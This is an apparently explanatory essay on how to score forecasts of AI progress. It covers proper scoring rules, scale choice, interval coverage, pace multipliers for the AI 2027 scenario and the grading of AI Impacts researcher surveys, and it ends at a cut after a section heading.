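When a forecaster's believed probability q is below 50%, the expected absolute error falls as the reported probability p falls, so the best report is 0%. Someone who believes 30% expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 30% and only 0.30 from saying 0%. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the honest report does better, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.30 for saying 0%. The two scores differ because reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of a yes/no outcome is "no" whenever the chance of "yes" is below half.

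Other sensible-looking rules have the same fault. One gives forecasters a reward equal to the probability density they placed on the outcome, meaning the probability per unit, such as 4% per percentage point. Someone whose real belief is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 expects a reward of 0.28 for reporting it, but almost 0.40 for reporting a narrow spike at its centre. Another rule penalizes the sum of the squared error and the forecast's variance, to encourage both accuracy and precision. Gneiting and Raftery show that forecasters do best under this rule by claiming complete certainty.

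### The Brier score and the log score

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Higher scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The 30% forecast scores ln(0.3) = −1.20. The expected score, q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is highest when p equals q, so this rule is strictly proper too. Some writers reverse the sign so that lower is better.

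The table scores the survey's median forecasts on the three questions about OpenAI's risk levels that resolved, all as "yes".

| Risk area | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| Average | | 0.26 | −0.72 |
| Average for answering 50% every time | | 0.25 | −0.69 |

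On both scores, the median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the group by, and the result depends on one that the organisers had expected to leave unresolved. Without that question, the averages are 0.14 and −0.47, much better than always answering 50%.

The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% have almost the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.61 and −6.91.

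The Brier and log scores differ in how much weight they give to different decisions. A precaution against an event is worth buying if the event's probability is higher than the cost ratio, which is the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. A company with a cost ratio of 5% should act on a forecast of 10%, and a company with a ratio of 40% should not. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that a proper score for a yes/no question is a weighted sum of the losses from wrong decisions over all possible cost ratios. The Brier score weights every ratio equally. The log score gives a ratio c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), so a ratio of 1% counts about 25 times as much as a ratio of 50%. This is the same as weighting the ratios evenly in logits instead of percentage points.

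Neither weighting is correct for every purpose. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so collecting more questions won't settle which score to use. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score and bases its peer scores on it. The case for the log score is stronger for forecasts of rare events with severe consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

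### CRPS and the spacing of thresholds

Most forecasts of AI progress concern quantities, not yes/no events. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, grades a whole predictive distribution against the number that occurred:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x. The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if x is at or above the actual outcome y, and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the quantity being forecast.

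The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for a single threshold. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score is equally likely to be 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and it turns out to be 80%. The forecast implies a 20% chance that the score will be at most 55%. The actual score was higher, so the Brier score for that threshold is 0.2² = 0.04, as it is for every threshold between 50% and 60%.

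| Thresholds | Forecast probability that the score is at most this | Did it happen? | Brier score | Brier score × width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 60% to 70% | 40% | No | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 70% to 80% | 60% | No | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 80% to 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to 6, so the CRPS is 6 points. An equivalent formula gives the same answer and is often easier to calculate:

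CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. In the example, the average distance from the outcome is 14 points and the average distance between two draws is 16, so the CRPS is 14 − 16/2 = 6. If the forecast is a single number, the two draws are always equal and the CRPS is the absolute error. A scorer can therefore rank point forecasts and full distributions together.

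For a normal curve with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that needs no integration. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ as the height of the standard normal curve and the area to the left of a point,

CRPS = σ × (z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π)

A forecast of OSWorld with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points would have had a z of 1.26 and a CRPS of 7.9 points, given the outcome of 72.6%. A single-number forecast of 60% would have scored 12.6 points.

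CRPS adds up Brier scores over thresholds, so the choice of scale determines where the thresholds are concentrated. If they are evenly spaced in percentage points, 80% of them lie between 10% and 90%. Consider a test of 300 problems, with scores kept at least half a problem away from 0 and 300. Only 34% of thresholds evenly spaced in logits lie between 10% and 90%, and the rest lie below 10% or above 90%.

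As with point forecasts, the choice of scale can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose the outcome is 90%. Gina thought 75% and 85% were equally likely, and Hugo thought the same of 95% and 99%. Hugo has the better CRPS in percentage points (6 against Gina's 7.5), but Gina has the better CRPS in logits (0.62 against Hugo's 1.16), because the logit scale gives much more weight to thresholds between 90% and 99%.

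### Questions with different amounts of uncertainty

CRPS also depends on how uncertain each question is. Suppose one question is about a benchmark scored in percent, where the true uncertainty is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and another is about RE-Bench, where scores run from 0 to about 2 and the true standard deviation is 0.1. A forecaster centres both curves correctly but makes them twice as wide as they should be. The relative error is the same on both questions, but the expected CRPS penalty for it is 100 times larger on the first.

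Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the formula for the expected CRPS when both the forecast and the truth are normal. If σ is the true spread and s is the forecast's spread, and the centres match,

expected CRPS = √(2(σ² + s²)/π) − s/√π

If the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a correctly centered normal forecast has an expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.564σ with the correct spread and 0.656σ with double that spread. The difference is about 0.092σ, which is 0.92 on the percentage question and 0.0092 on RE-Bench, so the RE-Bench forecast has little effect on the average of the two scores. Doubling the spread worsens the expected log score by ln(2) + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.32 on both questions, since σ cancels out.

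The next table adds the opposite mistake, which is a forecast half as wide as it should be. It also adds a third score, which the next paragraphs explain. Each entry is the expected loss compared with the correct forecast.

| Mistake | CRPS, true spread 10 | CRPS, true spread 0.1 | Log score, either question | Scaled CRPS, either question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 0.92 | 0.0092 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
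| Half as wide | 0.46 | 0.0046 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

The log score here has a property that Bolin and Wallin call *local scale invariance*, which means that a small mistake, measured relative to the true spread, gets the same penalty whatever that spread is. Under CRPS and absolute error the penalty grows in proportion to the spread, and under squared error it grows with the square of the spread.

A scorer might try to fix CRPS by dividing it by a baseline's score on each question, but Gneiting and Raftery note that such ratios are generally improper. Bolin and Wallin propose a *scaled CRPS* that stays proper:

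scaled CRPS = −E|X − y| / E|X − X′| − ½ ln(E|X − X′|)

Higher scores are better in this version. The first term divides the typical miss by the forecast's width, so a large miss lowers the score less if the forecast was wide. The second term lowers the score as the width grows, which discourages forecasters from claiming huge uncertainty to shrink the first term. In the benchmark example above, the scaled CRPS is −14/16 − ½ ln(16) = −2.26.

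Bolin and Wallin fitted a model of how many pedestrians walked along 227 stretches of street in Stockholm. Leaving out only about 20 of the busiest stretches halved the average CRPS, while the average scaled CRPS changed much less. In a simulation where uncertainty changed over time, the scaled CRPS and the log score identified the correct model more often than CRPS did.

They also describe cases where a scorer would want unequal weights. If the forecasts are of disease cases by county, equal weights would make each person in a small county count for more than each person in a large one. An investor in AI companies might likewise care about errors in dollars. But someone judging who understood AI progress has little reason to give a question more weight because the uncertainty in its outcome was numerically large. The scaled CRPS can't score a point forecast, because the width in its denominator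 is then zero.

### Transforming the numbers before scoring

Another solution is to keep CRPS and change the scale. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) argues for taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring quantities that grow exponentially. The same reasoning also applies to AI revenue and METR's time horizons.

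On the logarithmic scale, a forecast's error equals the error in its average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. The survey's median revenue forecast was too low by 0.64 on this scale. Because the forecast covered about a year, it also underestimated the continuous yearly growth rate by about 0.64.

Scoring in dollars penalizes an overestimate of the growth rate more than an equally large underestimate. The median respondent underestimated the growth rate by 0.64 and missed by $14.4 billion. A forecaster who overestimated it by the same amount would have predicted $57.8 billion and missed by $27.4 billion, nearly twice as much. This is a serious bias when the purpose is to learn whether people underestimated AI.

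Bosse and colleagues tested the effect of the transformation on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models, covering 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. They used a close approximation to CRPS. Without the transformation, scores mostly rose and fell with the size of the outbreak, and forecasts that missed a peak dominated the averages. With it, failing to predict an upswing from low numbers added relatively more to the penalty. The transformation mostly preserved the models' ranking on any single forecast but noticeably changed their ranking by average score. The forecast that combined the models ranked first with and without it.

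The scorer has to transform the forecasts and the outcomes before calculating the score, because taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS makes it improper. In Bosse and colleagues' simulation, a forecaster would get the best expected result by reporting a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1. They add that dividing by a past value, such as last year's revenue, is safe because everyone knows it in advance. Dividing by the outcome, as percentage error does, can make the score improper.

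Zero has no logarithm, so the common fix is to add a small constant to every value. Bosse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the constant matters little for values more than five times its size. On the survey's question about public concern, the median forecast misses by 1.16 in logarithms with no constant added. Adding 0.1 percentage points to both the forecast and the outcome reduces the miss to 1.06, and adding a full point reduces it to 0.61.

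The choice of scale doesn't matter for the log score if the score is only used to compare forecasters with each other. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) proves that the difference between two forecasts' log scores stays the same under any smooth one-to-one change of scale. Suppose the outcome on a benchmark is 90%, where one logit equals about 9 percentage points. Forecasts with densities of 0.05 and 0.02 per point have densities of 0.45 and 0.18 per logit. The ratio is 2.5 on both scales, so the log scores differ by 0.92 on both.

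CRPS has no such guarantee. In Du's example of two wind speed forecasts, forecast A has the better CRPS when the observed speed is below 11.5. Wind power depends on the cube of the speed, and when Du cubes the forecasts and the observation, the switching point moves to the equivalent of a speed of 11.9. For observed speeds between 11.5 and 11.9, which forecast scores better depends on whether the scorer uses speed or power.

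### What the log score costs

The log score has advantages, but it severely penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out to be wrong. Suppose Ivo gives 0.1% to an event and Jana gives it 10%, and it happens. Ivo's log score is now 4.6 lower than Jana's. If Ivo then gives 90% to a series of events that all happen, while Jana gives them 80%, Ivo gains 0.12 on each and needs 40 of them to catch up. Under the Brier score, 7 would be enough. If Ivo had given the first event 0%, the log score would be minus infinity, and no number of later successes could make up for it.

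Some organisers limit how low a log score can go. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that an influenza forecasting contest cut off log scores at −10, but a score with such a limit is no longer proper. Once a probability is small enough to score below the limit, a forecaster can cut it to zero without further penalty and move the remaining probability to more likely outcomes.

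Whether the log score's harshness is a defect depends on what the forecasts are for. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of an epidemic count that turned out to be 190, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and the other centred on 80 with a narrower spread. The forecast of 60 gets a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better) because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast of 80 does better on their distance-based score, which approximates CRPS (88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better, according to a 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues). It would also have better prepared a hospital planning its beds. Bracher and colleagues suggest using the log score when a single badly misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

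Du considers it a fault that CRPS depends on distance, because the score is best when the outcome lands at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that value no probability. This could easily happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark is equally likely to stall between 40% and 50% or to be almost solved, at 90% to 100%, with no chance of anything in between. An outcome of 70%, which the forecast ruled out, would get a CRPS of 11.7 points, better than the 12.9 for an outcome of 45%, in the middle of one of the predicted ranges. Du recommends always including the log score in an evaluation.

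The log score also needs a full density, which forecasters can game. Cybench has 40 tasks, so an ordinary score can only be a multiple of 2.5%. A forecaster could put all the probability into spikes 0.1 points wide at those multiples, which would multiply the density at the outcome by 25 and add 3.2 to the log score without any extra knowledge. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a forecasting challenge in 2005. Asking for the probability of each possible score instead of a density fixes it.

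### Scoring a median and an interval

Few people will write down a full distribution, and a scorer can't calculate a log score from a median and an 80% interval without inventing the rest of the curve. The *quantile loss*, also called *pinball loss*, scores each number separately. For a forecast F of the quantile at level τ (the 80th percentile has τ = 0.8),

quantile loss = τ(y − F) if the outcome y is at or above F
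quantile loss = (1 − τ)(F − y) if y is below F

For an 80th-percentile forecast, the loss is 0.8 for each unit the forecast is too low and 0.2 for each unit it is too high. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the value that the outcome has an 80% chance of staying below. Cotra's 80th percentile for AI revenue in December 2026 was $300 billion. If revenue turns out to be $200 billion, the loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The weights are swapped at the 20th percentile, so the loss on the $60 billion forecast is 0.2 × 140 = 28.

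The *interval score* combines the two ends of an interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

An 80% interval has an α of 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside it adds 10 to the score. Cotra's range from $60 billion to $300 billion is a 60% interval, so each billion outside it adds 5. An outcome of $200 billion is inside the range, so the interval score is just the width, 240. The two quantile losses give the same result, since they sum to 48 and 2/α is 5.

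To include the median m as well, Bracher and colleagues define a *weighted interval score*. With one 80% interval, it works out as

weighted interval score = (½|y − m| + 0.1 × interval score) / 1.5

Suppose Kim and Leo both gave the survey's median forecast of $16 billion for AI revenue. Kim's 80% interval was $10 billion to $25 billion, and Leo's was $8 billion to $40 billion. The table shows their scores for the actual outcome and for a hypothetical outcome of $17 billion.

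| Outcome | Forecaster | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30.4 billion | Kim | 15 | 54 | 69 | 9.4 |
| $30.4 billion | Leo | 32 | 0 | 32 | 6.9 |
| $17 billion | Kim | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1.3 |
| $17 billion | Leo | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2.5 |

Leo scored better for being cautious because revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected, and would have scored worse for it otherwise. Separating the width from the penalty also shows why a forecaster did badly. Most of Kim's interval score is the penalty for an outcome above the upper end of the range.

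The weighted interval score depends on units in the same way as CRPS, which it approximates more closely as forecasters supply more intervals. The remedy is also the same. A scorer can take the logarithm of each of the three numbers, because the 90th percentile of log revenue is the logarithm of the 90th percentile of revenue. Kim's and Leo's scores for the actual outcome then become 0.41 and 0.32. For benchmarks, the scorer can use logits, with the usual limit for intervals that end at 100%.

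Scorers need a separate rule for respondents who gave no interval. If they treat a lone median as a claim of certainty, its score is the full absolute error, or 14.4 for a forecast of $16 billion, and anyone with the same median and a sensible interval will score better. This matters for the AI Digest survey, where, for example, only 149 of the 380 people who answered the RE-Bench question gave a valid interval. Ranking medians separately from intervals is fairer. A better survey would ask everyone for at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and preferably more. The COVID-19 forecasts that Bosse and colleagues studied each had 23 percentiles.

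### Calibration and coverage

To check a forecaster's calibration, a scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares that probability with how often the events in each group happened. The corresponding check for intervals is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the outcome, which should be near 80% for 80% intervals. If coverage is much lower, the forecaster was overconfident or their estimates were badly off-centre.

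Epoch AI published the coverage of the survey's 80% intervals for each question.

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| AI company revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

These percentages correspond to 702 hits among 906 intervals, or 77.5%, which is close to the target. (The OSWorld figure may be based on the original resolution of 66.3%, which Epoch AI's discussion of that question still uses.) But the hit rate varied widely between questions, and more than two in five revenue intervals missed. Epoch AI found from the written explanations that many respondents seemed to extrapolate growth of two to three times a year, which didn't allow for a year as unusual as 2025.

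The 111 revenue intervals all concern the same outcome, so they are not 111 separate tests of calibration. Most of them can miss because of one surprise, or succeed because the result was predictable. The low coverage on revenue and Cybench is evidence that respondents were too sure about those two questions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they are overconfident in general.

Coverage is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster who answers "0% to 100%" on every benchmark question gets perfect coverage but provides no information. A forecaster can get exactly 80% coverage by giving that answer four times out of five and an absurdly narrow interval the fifth time. The interval score removes this incentive because it penalizes width, and lower scores are better. On Cybench, where the outcome was 82%, the interval from 0% to 100% scores 100, while an interval from 50% to 85% scores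 35. An interval from 45% to 75% misses by 7 points and scores 30 + 70 = 100, so this moderately overconfident forecast scores the same as the uninformative one.

A similar point holds for probabilities, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe a way to make it exact. They split the average of a proper score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Discrimination* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and *uncertainty* measures how unpredictable the events are to someone who knows only how often they happen overall. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to ten events, of which six happen, and 20% to another ten, of which two happen. Overall, 40% of the events happen. The average Brier score is 0.22, made up as follows:

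- Miscalibration is 0.02, because the forecasts of 80% should have been 60%.
- Discrimination is 0.04, because the two groups really did differ.
- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Another forecaster who said 40% for all 20 events would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.24, which is worse, because the overconfident forecaster knew something useful about which events were more likely. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as precise as possible while keeping them calibrated, and a proper score measures both precision and calibration. Calibration checks are still useful alongside a proper score because they show a forecaster what to fix.

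Seven questions are too few to check one person's calibration this way. If the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated respondent would have all seven outcomes fall inside their intervals 21% of the time, and four or fewer 15% of the time. But the questions are not independent, because five of them concern benchmarks that tend to rise together. A year of unexpectedly fast progress can therefore push several outcomes above the same person's intervals.

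## Scoring forecasts of dates and of the pace of progress

The measures covered so far fix a date and compare the forecast level with the actual one. A scorer can also fix the level and compare dates, which gives a miss in months or years:

time miss = date forecast for a level − date AI reached it

A positive miss means that AI reached the forecast level earlier than predicted. Misses on a benchmark, a company's revenue and the size of a training run can be averaged together because the misses are all in units of time. Measuring misses in time also works when a benchmark saturates, as FrontierMath has.

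### Why a miss in time needs a forecast path

To find when a forecaster expected AI to reach a given score, the scorer needs a forecast path, which gives a predicted score for every date. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. If 2030 means the end of that year, a path that is straight in percentage points between these forecasts reaches 94% in October 2030, and one that is straight in logits reaches it in April 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026, 4.1 years earlier than on the first path and 3.6 years earlier than on the second. The choice of scale still matters, but much less than it did for the size of the miss in points.

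A forecast that gives only a single number leaves the scorer with less to work with. Todd forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and the best score was already 53% a year before that. AI therefore passed 23% at least a year early, but the scorer can't tell how early it reached 53%, because Todd gave no date for that score. Revenue forecasts often have the same gap. Todd notes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the total was $100 billion by July, at least five months early.

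Time is a poor unit for measuring forecast error where a path is nearly flat, because a tiny difference in level becomes a large difference in dates. At 94%, Todd's logit path rises by about 6 points a year. A score at that level on 300 problems has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of problems, which equals roughly three months of progress on that path. Time also fails for quantities that go up and down. The share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem could cross 1% several times, so no single date would be right.

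### The pace multiplier

A delay of four months is serious for a forecast that covers half a year and trivial for one that covers ten years. The AI Futures Project allowed for this when it graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. It estimated a *pace multiplier* for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast. The project defines the multiplier in words. The simplest formula that fits is

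pace multiplier = time the forecast allowed for a change / time the change took

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading companies reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI was valued at $500 billion as of October. The change took about six months instead of the forecast two, so the multiplier is about 0.33.

When AI has not yet reached the forecast level, the scorer can compare gains over the same period instead. With F, A and S as the forecast, outcome and starting value,

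pace multiplier = (A − S) / (F − S)

The two formulas agree if the forecast path is a straight line. A quantity that grows exponentially should be converted to logarithms first, which makes its path straight. Suppose a forecaster expected a time horizon to grow 16-fold in a year and it grew 4-fold. It doubled twice instead of the forecast four times, a pace of 0.5. Without logarithms, the gain was 3 times the starting value instead of the forecast 15 times, a pace of 0.2.

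The scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They reached 74.5%, a pace of 0.19, or 0.54 if the starting score is the single-attempt 62%. The pace also depends on the grading date. By the end of 2025, the best score was 80.9%. A straight path from 72% in December 2024 to 85% in mid-2025 would have reached that level in about four months, but AI took twelve, so the pace from the 72% starting score had risen to 0.34.

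The grade for METR's time horizon depended heavily on the choice of forecast path. The AI Futures Project found that the 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of one path and 0.66 times the pace of a faster one. The project had originally shown the faster path on a graph, which contained an error. The slower path was a central one from its April 2025 model, chosen from those in which AI overtakes human programmers in March 2027. Its newer model would have given a figure between the two.

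Both multipliers are legitimate. The 0.66 is measured against the graph that readers saw, and the 1.04 against the model behind it. A scorer who wants to know whether to trust the forecasters' published claims should use the graph, including its errors. The project was right to report both numbers, but it would have been better to publish the path as a table of dates and values at the start.

The remaining categories were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run, about which the project was very uncertain. AI's speed-up of companies' own software research was behind, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. The forecasters estimated this outcome themselves, so the grade depends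 on how accurate their estimate is.

### How averaging changes the headline

The AI Futures Project's headline estimate was that progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, a method that gives 58% to 66% depending on how means and medians are used. Without grouping by category, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

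The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. If those seven averaged 0.9, for example, the other eight would have to average about 0.62 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The project preferred the category figures because it considers computing power less central to the pace of AI progress than the other areas, and because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing. This argument is reasonable, but the project made it after seeing the results. Someone who thinks computing power drives progress in the other areas could defend 84% just as well.

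The choice of average matters because the project used the multiplier to revise its forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. At 65% of the pace, these periods stretch to about 32 and 51 months, which matches the project's revised range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation with the other averages.

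| Average | Pace | Start of the takeoff | End of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario as written | 1.00 | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Mean of individual predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Project's headline | 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |

The choice of averaging method alone moves the forecast end of the takeoff by a year. (The project then pushed its own range back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expects growth in computing power and staff to slow.) Pace multipliers are also ratios, so a geometric mean suits them better than an arithmetic one.

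In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) graded the scenario again and put the pace at about 70% to 90%, entirely above the February range. If the project counted both from April 2025 and weighed the evidence in the same way, the difference implies that progress sped up markedly. At 65%, AI covered about 6 months of the scenario in the first 9 months. At 80%, the middle of the new range, it covered about 13 months of the scenario in 16. It would then have covered 7 months of the scenario in the latest 7, which matches the predicted pace. Using 70% and 90% instead of 80% gives a recent pace of 0.8 to 1.2 times the predicted one. A single multiplier measured from the start hides such changes, so a scorer should also publish one for each period.

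Revenue has been well above the scenario's forecast. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd also notes that *AI 2027* described the outcome its writers thought most likely, not their median, and that their most likely date was earlier than their median date. Such a scenario should usually get a pace below 1, so a low pace is weak evidence that the writers' actual beliefs were too aggressive.

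### A mathematics milestone forecast for 2054

Many forecasts about AI concern a single event with no intermediate levels. The best-known recent miss comes from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. In the December 2024 round, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording from the 2023 round, and the questions are almost identical every year, according to AI Impacts's FAQ. The task was to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 respondents expected this to take 27 years, or until about 2050.

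Respondents were asked when the task would become feasible, not when someone would do it. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. The milestone therefore has several possible dates.

The latest date is September 2026. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reported OpenAI's solution on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. According to *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* (Digital Journal, 2026), the work took days and cost millions of dollars in computing power. Since a lab solved the problem by September 2026, the task was feasible by about September 2025 under the survey's definition.

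An earlier result may also qualify. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. The problem was long-standing and unsolved, though less famous than a Millennium Prize problem.

The next table compares each date with the forecast of 2054, taking the wait from December 2024 as 29 years.

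| Date chosen for the milestone | Miss in years | Forecast wait ÷ actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026: Navier–Stokes solved | 27 | 17 |
| May 2026: 80-year-old conjecture disproved | 28 | 20 |
| September 2025: Navier–Stokes feasible | 28 | 40 |
| May 2025: 80-year-old conjecture feasible | 29 | 70 |

The error in calendar years is nearly the same whichever date the scorer picks. The pace multiplier, which is the ratio of expected to actual waiting time, varies by a factor of four because the actual wait was so short. The latest date is the soundest choice because the survey named this kind of problem and any earlier date makes the error larger. Using that date, AI reached the milestone at least 17 times as fast as the median researcher expected.

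Neither measure is enough alone. Someone who expects a result in two years and gets it after six weeks is also wrong by a factor of 17, but few people would have planned differently. A miss of five years is small for a forecast of 2100 but large for a forecast of next year. The logarithm of the ratio is the better default for comparing forecasts over different horizons, and the miss in years should appear next to it.

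### Milestones that AI has not reached

Scoring only the milestones that AI has reached makes forecasts look too late, even when they are perfect. Suppose Noah correctly believes that each of 100 milestones has the same small chance of happening in any year, with a median wait of 20 years. After four years, AI will have reached about 13 of them, all at least 16 years before Noah's median. A scorer who looked only at those 13 would conclude that Noah badly underestimated AI, even though his forecast implied that about 13 would arrive this early.

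Checking a forecast before its date has passed biases the score, because the milestone can already have arrived early but can't yet have arrived late. Choosing the mathematics question after AI had solved the problem has a similar effect. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, including installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which respondents expected AI to be able to do in 17 years. A fair score of the respondents has to cover all 39 tasks.

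The remedy is to score every milestone as a yes/no forecast, using the probability that each forecaster gave to it happening *by today*. Mia believes the same as Noah, except that her median wait is 5 years.

| | Noah | Mia |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 20 years | 5 years |
| Average miss on the 13 reached milestones | about 18 years | about 3 years |
| Probability of "by today" after four years | 12.9% | 42.6% |
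| Average Brier score, all 100 (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Average log score, all 100 (higher is better) | −0.39 | −0.59 |

Mia looks far better on the milestones AI reached but does worse on the full set, because Mia expected AI to reach about 43 milestones and it reached 13. Scorers should fix the date of the check in advance, for example 31 December each year, so that they can't choose the day after a breakthrough.

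A single probability for a distant year is a weak test of a forecaster. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This has now happened, so the forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. Todd's estimate of 7% by December 2027 gets 0.86. The two questions differ in their deadlines and in what counts, so the scores are weak evidence of who understood the problem better. A scorer needs probabilities for several dates from the same person.

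### The AI Impacts surveys

The earlier rounds of the AI Impacts survey show how much unreached milestones matter. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded 352 researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones, using the median year for each. By 2023, six milestones had come earlier than expected and six were late, so Alexander concluded that the researchers had been about right.

That verdict depends on counting milestones as late if their forecast dates had passed without AI reaching them. Alexander's table has 11 reached milestones. Six, including writing simple Python programs, came four or five years early, two came in the forecast year, and three came up to a year late. Those 11 alone arrived 2.1 years early on average, which would suggest that the researchers had underestimated the pace of progress. Another five milestones, including folding laundry and beating the best players of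 the video game Angry Birds, had median dates before 2023 but had not been reached. Counting each of those as late by the time that had passed up to 2023 reduces the average to 0.8 years early. The true average must be closer to zero or on the late side, because AI had still not reached those five.

For the 2022 round, Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. The count of late milestones is uninformative because the earliest median date in the table was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023.

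There is better evidence that the 2022 researchers underestimated the pace of progress. They had given eight of the nine milestones reached less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. As a rough approximation, suppose they gave each of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2023. Since nine happened, their average log score would be −0.72, worse than the −0.69 for answering 50% every time. If 10% had been the right probability, they could have expected −0.33. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey, including an AI beating top poker players in 2019, and the researchers may have thought these were trick questions. Without those three, the average is still poor, at −0.56.

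The nine early arrivals were not all independent, however, because ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five of the milestones at once. The scorer also has to decide when each milestone was reached, and Alexander's two tables differ on this. The 2016 table lists transcribing speech as well as a human and reconstructing a scene from video as reached, but the 2022 table lists both as unreached. Counting them would raise the 2022 total from nine to 11.

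Alexander attributes the change between rounds to many respondents giving a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone date moved back by three years. Answering this way can produce a good score in one round and a terrible one in the next without any change in skill. The mathematics question fits the pattern, with an expected wait of 27 years in 2023 and about 29 a year later.

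### Getting a probability "by today" from a survey

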